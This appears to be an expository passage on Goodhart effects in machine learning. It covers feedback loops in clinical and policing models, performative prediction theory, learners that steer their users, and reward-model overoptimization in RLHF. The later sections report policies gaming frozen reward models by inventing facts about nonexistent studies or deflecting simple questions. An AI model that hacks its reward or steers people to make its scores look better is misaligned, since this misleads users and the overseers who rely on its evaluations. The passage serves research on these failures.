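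Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove the general result for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, which splits patients into two groups. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group's outcome is certain. Before deployment, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. If treatment never lowers the chance of that outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall. Deployment is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefited from it or gives treatment to a group that is harmed by it. These results hold regardless of how accurate the model was before deployment.

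The same change in AUC can therefore mean opposite things:

| Predicted outcome | Treated now | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | Those likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
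| Bad, such as a heart attack | Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes the ordinary case in which a model succeeds. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and a new model leads doctors to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Withdrawing the model because of its poor accuracy would be a serious mistake.

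In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which AUC rose, even when the treatment helped on average and its effects were not extreme. The formal results don't cover continuous features. They also don't cover a hospital that already treated some patients and not others, which is probably the more common situation.

Calibration is a more informative check here. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. Either doctors treat each group as before, or their changes to treatment made no difference. The radiotherapy model fails this check because it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survive. Survival below the predicted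 rate suggests that using the model harmed patients, although some other change in care could have caused it. If the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 20% and appear calibrated, which will hide the possible harm.

### Which loops are Goodhart effects

Pagan and colleagues describe five kinds of feedback loop, which fall into three groups. Some change what people measure, either the recorded features or which cases enter the training data. Some change the outcome. Others change the people, either their characteristics or who remains in the system.

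All of these can cause *distribution shift*, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes shifts that a deployed model causes from outside changes such as an ageing population. It also distinguishes *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes, from *concept shift*, where the relationship between features and outcomes changes. A shift that a model causes is a causal Goodhart effect only if it also makes a proxy diverge from its goal.

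| The loop changes | A causal Goodhart effect | Only distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Recorded crime rises because police patrol more | A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| The outcome | Measured accuracy rises because patients lose a useful treatment | Follow-up care prevents predicted readmissions, and the hospital judges the model by readmissions |
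| The people | Average accuracy rises because badly served users leave | A triage system changes which patients arrive, but not what their symptoms mean |

The lender and the police both get data only where they act, but they treat the gaps differently. A lender normally treats a rejected applicant's repayment as unknown, whereas an unpatrolled street appears on a crime map as a street with no crime. If the lender recorded every rejected applicant as a default, it would have the same problem as the police.

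Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that works less well for non-native speakers, who may then stop using it. Suppose the system gets 95% of words right for 80 native speakers and 70% for 20 non-native speakers, an average of 90%. If the non-native speakers leave, average accuracy rises to 95%, though the system serves nobody better. This is a causal Goodhart effect if the company running the system uses average accuracy to judge how well it serves the public.

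Feedback loops that change people's tastes are harder to classify. If a news recommender makes its readers more interested in crime stories, and they then click on more of them, their clicks may still track their interests accurately. Whether the proxy has failed depends on whether the designer meant to serve readers' earlier interests or their current ones.

The hospital in the radiotherapy example used two proxies. The first was predicted survival, which it used as a proxy for benefit from treatment. This proxy was already wrong before anyone acted on the predictions, so the feedback loop did not cause that error. The causal effect is in the second proxy, accuracy, which the hospital used to judge the model. Accuracy rose because of the harm.

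Isaac argues, against Manheim and Garrabrant, that every genuine Goodhart effect requires an intervention in the process that generates the data. This would exclude the regressional effect but keep the causal one. He also classes the policing loop as adversarial, but he defines adversarial effects as cases where a policy changes people's incentives and they intentionally undermine the measure. Officers who honestly record what they find don't fit that definition, so "causal" seems the better label.

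*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys research on *performative prediction*, in which predictions change what they predict. It argues that performative prediction is more than a new name for Goodhart's law, because the environment can change without deliberate manipulation. For example, a navigation app may recommend the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. This distinction works if Goodhart's law means gaming, but under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition the app is a clear case of the causal Goodhart effect, because drivers acting on the predicted travel time make the actual time differ from it.

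### Randomising decisions and measuring outside the loop

The most direct remedy is to make some decisions without the model. Police could choose the district for 10% of patrols by tossing a coin and estimate crime from those patrols alone. This removes the effect of earlier records, but it is slow. If patrols find crime on 60% of days in one district and 50% in the other, the police need nearly 400 random patrols in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because only 10% of patrols are random, this takes about 7,700 patrols in total. Some random patrols will also go to the district where the police expect them to do less good.

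Withholding a treatment at random from patients who may need it is harder to justify. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, in which some caregivers get access to the model and others do not, and researchers compare the average outcomes of their patients. These trials need more patients than trials that randomise individuals, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of just 0.02 between their outcomes, a cluster trial needs about twice as many. It also tests only one version of the model, while a hospital may retrain it every month.

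Researchers can instead build models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model could have shown that fast-growing tumours were the ones to treat. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, these models need either large, good-quality randomised trials with detailed patient data, or observational data in which no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. The second condition is hard to check.

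An easier option is to reuse decisions that the model did not influence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions affected, and looking for cases where doctors had no access to AI predictions or treated the patient despite a poor predicted outcome. This leaves less data to learn from. The patients treated despite the prediction are also probably not typical, since their doctors presumably had some reason for hope that the model missed. Hospitals could get a more representative sample by hiding the prediction for randomly chosen patients, though those patients would lose any benefit of a good model.

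Finally, one can measure the goal from outside the loop, as Lum and Isaac did with the drug survey. Outside measures have their own errors. The survey counted drug users by where they lived, and surveys are rarely detailed enough to compare single streets. Calls from residents are more detailed but only partly independent of policing. Isaac cites research that found victims reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police. Another study he cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude, which a police department relying on those calls would have recorded as a fall in crime.

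## Fitting the loop and steering it: two optima for the same predictor

In a feedback loop, a model can predict well either by matching the outcomes that people produce in response to its predictions or by changing those outcomes so that they are easier to predict. Police or hospitals that refit a model to their latest records are trying only to match the outcomes. The theory of performative prediction formalizes this difference.

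### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model by its parameters, θ. Their *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the distribution of the data that arrive once people use the model with those parameters. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it causes itself:

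PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a data point z. The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data.

Each round of repeated retraining treats the data that the last model caused as fixed and finds the parameters with the lowest loss on them. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it causes returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each model is evaluated on the data it causes.

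*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. A team can check stability with data from one deployment by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to check because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the team would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that its own deployment would produce.

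### A coin that follows the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a visible feature x, equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, but the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. Here μ is the real signal in the feature, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the true probability. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. On the answer site, x might record whether an author is experienced, and heads might mean that a reader approves. The prediction would affect the result if readers were more willing to approve of answers that the site rates highly.

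Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk works out as 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, starting from θ = 0:

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads if x = 1 | Actual chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| Retrained once | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
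| Retrained twice | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained three times | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable model | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model, even though only the stable model is calibrated. The expected loss is the squared gap between the predicted and actual chance of heads, plus the coin's variance, p(1 − p), where p is the actual chance. These terms are 0 and 0.1875 for the stable model, and 0.0044 and 0.1789 for the optimal model. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more predictable, reducing the variance by more than it increases the squared gap.

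If predictions undermine themselves, the optimal model understates instead. With ε = −0.2, the stable θ is 0.167 and the optimal θ is 0.143.

This example shows exactly how a loop that drifts differs from one that something exploits. With the same coin, loss and range of possible models, a loop that refits to past data drifts to 0.25, while a procedure that gets credit for moving the coin goes on to 0.333. Ordinary retraining would undo this steering. If engineers deployed the optimal model and then retrained it, θ would fall to 0.267 in one round and then continue towards 0.25.

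### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd, and ε is less than γ/β.

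Suppose two models differ by d. The data they cause differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most εβd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two minima are at most εβd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together. In the coin example, the distance to the stable model falls to a fifth each round, from 0.25 to 0.05 to 0.01.

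Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome gives 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and no single model is stable. Even when stable models exist, they can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that once retraining pushes models apart by more than a slight amount, finding a stable one is PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

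Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, largely avoid this problem by letting the deployer choose at random among past versions of the model. They prove that the resulting mixture approaches stability if the learning algorithm has "no regret", meaning that its average loss on the data that arrived ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond to predictions. In the contrary example, training on all past outcomes instead of the latest one gives the predictions 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and so on, which approach one half.

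So a predictive loop can settle even when its predictions influence people strongly. But this kind of regret compares models on the same data, so it doesn't count the benefit of a model that causes better data, and a loop can settle on a poor model. Farina and Perdomo note that stable models can have the highest performative risk of all. Suppose, in the coin example, that μ is 0, so the feature carries no signal of its own, and ε is 0.6. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.6 each round, so the model ends up predicting 50% every time, with a loss of 0.25. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.2θ², which is highest at θ = 0, where the loop settles. A model that predicted heads with certainty whenever x = 1 would be right 80% of the time, with a loss of 0.2.

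Real loops also retrain on samples, so errors in one round affect the data in the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies how to measure the resulting uncertainty, and notes that language-model systems that help produce their own training data have the same kind of feedback. With 1,000 tosses per round, the original coin model would typically stay within about 0.014 of its stable value. A fifth of each error carries over to the next round, which barely increases the typical deviation. With ε = 0.9, nine tenths would carry over, and the typical deviation would more than double.

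### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the performative risk into two parts. Let R(φ, θ) be the loss of model θ on the data that an earlier model φ caused. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first term is the loss on existing data, and reducing it is *learning*. The bracketed term is the change in loss from changing the data, and reducing it is *steering*.

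Suppose the site is using the stable coin model and considers replacing it with the optimal one. On stored data, the new model's loss is 0.1944, which is worse than the current 0.1875. Deploying the new model changes the coin, which lowers its loss by 0.0111 to 0.1833. A team that compares models on stored data would therefore reject the new model, while a team that runs an A/B test, in which random groups of users get different models, would probably adopt it. This can happen without either team wanting to influence users or knowing that the model does.

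An A/B test can also mislead the team that runs it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a navigation company that tries a new model on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. A quick route may stay quick while only those drivers take it, but become congested when everyone does. In their worst case, people in the sample react in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them wrong. They also find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. When they applied their theory to German employment records, the guarantee on how well a model would generalize became weaker as the job centre assigned more people to job training.

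A firm's *performative power* limits how much it can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues define this power as the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause by changing its model. If this power is P, and the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, ordinary supervised learning comes within 4LP of the lowest possible performative risk.

Competition can reduce this power. Suppose each user of the coin model follows one of several sites at random, while every site is scored on all users. If each site minimizes its own performative risk given what the others do, a lone site chooses θ = 0.333, two sites each choose 0.286 and ten each choose 0.256. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that the outcome approaches a stable point as the number of firms in such a market grows. If the firms collude, they return to the monopolist's optimum. So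 two sites with identical training procedures could differ greatly in how much they steer.

This power can be measured without access to a firm's models. Hardt and colleagues show that the effect of display position on clicks gives a lower bound on it, provided that what one viewer sees does not affect what another consumes. An experiment that swaps the answer site's top two answers would therefore measure some of the site's power over its readers.

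### How steering enters without a plan

A system can steer without a model of its users or any ability to plan, for example by following the gradient of the performative risk. When engineers train the coin model on stored data, the gradient of the loss is zero at θ = 0.25, so training stops. The gradient of the performative risk has an extra term, −2εθ, because changing θ also changes the coin. At θ = 0.25 this term is −0.1, so the performative risk still falls as θ rises. Engineers can estimate the term by deploying slightly different versions and comparing their losses. Fybish and Susnjak list methods of this kind, such as performative gradient descent, that deliberately minimize the performative risk.

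Another way is through rewards that arrive later. Krueger and colleagues built a small game in which a learner either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always defect. If training weights the next reward more than half as much as the present one, cooperating gives a higher weighted total. "Cooperation" is the unwanted behaviour here, because it stands for accepting a loss now to create a more favourable situation later.

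Selection among models can have the same effect even if each model learns only from immediate results. Almost no learners cooperated until Krueger and colleagues added their outer loop, which copies the best learners over the worst. Many then cooperated, and cooperation was more common with larger populations (10, 100 and 1,000 were tested) and more frequent selection.

The result was similar for pure prediction. In this test, a model predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for the current step was zero for each. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed all the variance from the other at the next step. Such a prediction immediately added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error but made the later prediction easier. With ordinary gradient descent, the model kept predicting zero, while the outer loop, with a large population, often produced the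 prediction above 0.5.

Part of the explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period. However, cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago. It is therefore receiving the reward for that earlier choice when selection takes place, and that reward counts in favour of its current behaviour.

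They found support for this in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, 10 of 30 learners still came to cooperate most of the time. These learners were given a particular starting state and one artificial memory, without which they always defected. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often such failures happen, but it shows that setting the weight on future rewards to zero doesn't guarantee a short-sighted learner.

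Their news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article, is closer to a real system. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The researchers ran 20 pairs of trials with 20 learners each, with and without the outer loop, which selected learners for accuracy every ten steps.

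A recommender might change users more just because it is more accurate, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. Learners from the outer loop changed users more than ordinary learners did above 60% accuracy, and less below it. This fits the idea that a learner must be fairly capable to benefit from steering. But the pattern held only when the initial mix of users was fairly even and the audience changed faster than its interests, so it may not carry over to real platforms.

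Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call *context swapping*. They moved learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence would benefit the next learner. In the two small tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level, with one exception: with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the news recommender, it had no significant effect on how much users changed.

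### When steering is a Goodhart effect

In the coin example, steering lowers the true expected loss. If the designer wants only low loss after deployment, the proxy and the goal are the same, and nothing has gone wrong. Steering is a Goodhart effect only if accuracy is a proxy for something else the designer wants.

One such goal is honest information. A reader who sees "83%" and plans around it is worse informed than one who sees "75%" and can rely on it. A proper scoring rule, such as squared loss, rewards a forecaster for reporting its true beliefs, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the report does affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score is almost never honest, under fairly mild assumptions about how predictions influence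 outcomes.

They simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.100, and the middle half of cases fell between 0.042 and 0.138. The optimal coin model has a distance of 0.094 on the same measure, which is fairly typical. For questions with two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the distance arbitrarily small, but it has to weight accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can make the distance arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

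The other kind of goal is a good outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecaster can honestly publish a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, because publishing any of these makes a run that likely. With squared loss, forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, 0.09, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. Forecasting a run with certainty has the lowest expected loss, 0.054, because it makes a run 94.6% likely and the bank almost certain to fail.

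If the newspaper uses accuracy to measure how well it serves its readers, this is a causal Goodhart effect, because the forecast changes the proxy by damaging the goal. Optimizing for accuracy can therefore produce causal effects too, and stronger ones than predictive loops do, without readers or bank customers trying to game anything.

Removing the incentive to steer does not make the loop safe either. Oesterheld and colleagues show that retraining against a fixed set of outcomes leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, as does no-regret learning. But in the bank example, repeated retraining moves any starting forecast below 60% to 10% and any above 60% to 90%. A newspaper that started at 65% would drift towards a probable bank run, even though each forecast along the way would be off by at most about two percentage points.

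## Optimizing against a fixed evaluator: where the proxy stops working

A newspaper that retrains its forecaster keeps comparing forecasts with new outcomes. By contrast, developers who train a language model against a reward model often fit the reward model once, freeze it, and then adjust the language model towards whatever raises the score. The reward model's errors stay the same while the language model's outputs keep changing.

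### How a policy leaves the evaluator's range

The *policy* is the model that produces the outputs. The usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. The starting policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer.
2. Engineers fit a reward model r to these choices, usually by assuming that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).
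3. They adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A simpler alternative is best-of-n, which only selects among answers and leaves the policy alone.

Engineers have trained the reward model only on answers that the starting policy tends to write. The KL divergence measures how far optimization moves the policy away from these answers. To calculate it, divide each answer's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average the result over answers from the optimized policy.

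For best-of-n we can work this out exactly. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a policy 5.9 nats from the starting policy (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), and picking the best of 60,000 gives one 10.0 nats away.

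Best-of-n returns only answers that the starting policy could have written. It leaves the reward model's range only in that it reaches answers that are very rare in the training data. If that data contains 180,000 answers, only about three of them will rank in the top 1/60,000. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Answers that the starting policy would practically never write can become common.

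### The gold-model experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how performance on the true goal changes as a policy is optimized against a proxy. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 10,000 of which they held out for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

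The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, but the first, which they chose using n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

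The best-of-n gain peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. For n = 1,000, d is 2.4, so an α of 1 roughly matches the earlier example with equal variances, where the best of 1,000 items had a V of 2.3.

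| Candidates (n) | d | Gain if β = 0 | Gain if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gain peaks at about 1,400 candidates and then falls slowly, because d grows only with the square root of log n. It would take about 200 billion candidates to lose the whole gain. A team that stopped at 100 candidates would miss only 6% of the maximum gain.

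One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among 100, and also among 1,000, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored even higher on the gold model than the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

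The gold model is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies. When both differ from human judgement in the same way, the experiment does not detect the error. Gao and colleagues also point out that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people really want. The measured gap therefore probably underestimates the gap that would matter in practice.

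### What the two coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues mapped their results onto Manheim and Garrabrant's four effects:

- Regressional: the proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d. The amount by which α falls short of that line's slope is the regressional effect.
- Extremal: β mostly reflects answers that are unlike the reward model's training data.
- Causal: if informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to score length itself. Selecting on its score then gives longer answers that are no better. In these curves this would look like the regressional effect.
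- Adversarial: they expected none, because the policies were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the formulas might break down for policies that are.

The fall in the gold score is the main evidence for a separate extremal effect, because independent normal noise cannot produce it. Under such noise, the shrinkage formula implies that the average V of the selected items rises whenever their average U does, so the noise can slow the rise in V but not reverse it.

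*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) generalizes this argument with a proof. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so changing their scale makes no difference if the order stays the same. If the ranks of score and quality are related as they would be for two positively correlated normal variables, adding candidates always helps. If quality falls as candidates are added, the relationship must therefore be different among the highest scores.

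Heavy-tailed error could also cause that, as in the newspaper links example. But there is more direct evidence that distance from the training data matters. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tracked the difference between the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. After the policy's answers had come to resemble the reward model's training data, the difference grew again as they moved away from it.

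An evaluator can also lack information about rare answers without causing the true score to fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse an ideal evaluator that gives every answer its expected true score, given the preference data. If the data contain no information about an answer, it gets the average score. Optimizing against this evaluator cannot lower the expected true score, and the gains stop when the data provide no further information. So the harm comes from confident extrapolation, such as continuing to reward length far beyond the lengths in the data.

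Reading α as a measure of the noise in the reward model is less convincing for reinforcement learning. Measuring the KL divergence in bits instead of nats would make every d about 1.2 times larger and increase log d by a constant, which would move part of β into α. For best-of-n, the same change would only rescale the two coefficients. In the experiments, α changed with the size of the reward model under best-of-n, but was almost the same for every size under reinforcement learning. If α measured only the noise in the reward model, it should have changed under both.

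### Larger evaluators, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. More preference data helped too, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their model, where true scores are normal with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

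σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best of m normal draws is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a quarter, and the useful KL divergence from 8.7 to 13.3 nats. In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly with √log M. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square-root form.

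In the 2022 experiments, a larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy had less to gain from optimization because it started out better.

Later results are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on only two sizes. It also cites work that trained models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak evaluator that grades answers on a list of criteria. Among the criteria this evaluator newly credited, the share that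 a stronger panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three policies.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger policies peaked earlier when the evaluator reasoned before giving a score. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, a 4-billion one around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of training. With evaluators that gave only an answer, larger policies did better throughout. These results do not necessarily contradict the 2022 finding, because a larger policy may move further in each step. Plotting the same runs against KL divergence would help settle this.

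### Retraining the evaluator

If the evaluator fails because the answers have left its range, the obvious remedy is to collect judgements on the new answers and retrain it. The formula for reinforcement learning gives a prediction. Split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k, with a new reward model for each:

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining adds β·d·log(k) and doesn't change the α term. This assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. So the earlier prediction that retraining doesn't change the regressional effect is an assumption. New data could well reduce the noise too.

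Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. A single round peaks at d = 4.5, with a gain of 1.8. Four rounds over the same total distance give a gain of 4.3. If the four rounds continue to their new peak at d = 17.9, they give 7.2, four times the single-round maximum. In general, k rounds multiply the maximum gain by k, but Gao and colleagues say that this can hold only up to some number of rounds.

In each of four rounds, Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 and 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds with the policy restarted each time, it stayed positive beyond that point. Training the reward model on the preferences from all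 rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original state each time worked best.

The direction of the prediction was therefore right, but the assumptions mostly failed:

- The coefficients did not stay constant. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, and the gains levelled off after about three.
- The best method gives no test of whether distances add up, because every restart sets the distance back to zero. When the researchers instead continued from the last policy, the KL divergence did accumulate, but the gains did not. Policies that had overoptimized early rarely recovered, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold score never rose above zero.

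The formula describes a policy that continues from round to round, which was the worst option in the experiment. This is likely because the experiment's runs went far past the peak, while each round in the formula ends after a short distance, before much harm is done. Retraining the evaluator corrects the scores but does not undo what the policy has already learned. Continued training also makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves fewer good alternatives to reinforce.

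Reddy M and Karmakar compared a frozen reward model with a retrained one on programming tasks, where running the program gives the true score. Optimizing against the frozen model raised the proxy score while the true score fell by 90%. When they kept refitting the model on a 10% stream of real test results, the true score ended up six times as high as with the frozen one. Refitting on the same number of labels from a language model worked less well, so the benefit came partly from the quality of the labels.

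Wolf and colleagues point out that the theory of performative prediction applies when the evaluator is retrained. The reward model is the predictor, and it shapes the policy's answers, which are the data it is retrained on. The usual guarantee that retraining converges to a stable model often fails here, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy, and therefore very different data.

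### Falls, plateaus and bad habits

By 2026 researchers had found overoptimization in several kinds of training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, it also occurs in direct preference training, sometimes before the model has finished one pass through the data. But the true score does not always fall.

In a small set of possible programs, Reddy M and Karmakar found that the true score of programs selected by a simple learned evaluator peaked at around 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while selection by running the programs reached 0.83. In a much larger set of programs, the score plateaued with a similar evaluator and was still rising at 4,096 candidates with a stronger one.

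Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, also found a plateau. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models from two families, Qwen and Llama, and measured the share of the gain in proxy score that the gold score did not match. By the end of training, this share was 41% to 66%, depending on the pairing, although the gold score had hardly fallen from its peak.

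The regressional effect alone would leave a constant share of the proxy's gain unmatched by the true score. If the noise is normal and both scores are measured in standard deviations, that share equals 1 minus their correlation, however far optimization has gone. In one run, the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The data can therefore show more than simple noise even if the true score hasn't fallen.

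Not all of this extra part is extremal, however. The Qwen reward model already scored invented details above honest uncertainty on answers from the starting policies. Policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and the like in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%, so training amplified an error already present in the original range. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. On answers from the Qwen starting policy, the Llama reward model had scored invented details and honest uncertainty about equally. It scored deflection higher only on that policy's answers after training, so this failure may be partly extremal.

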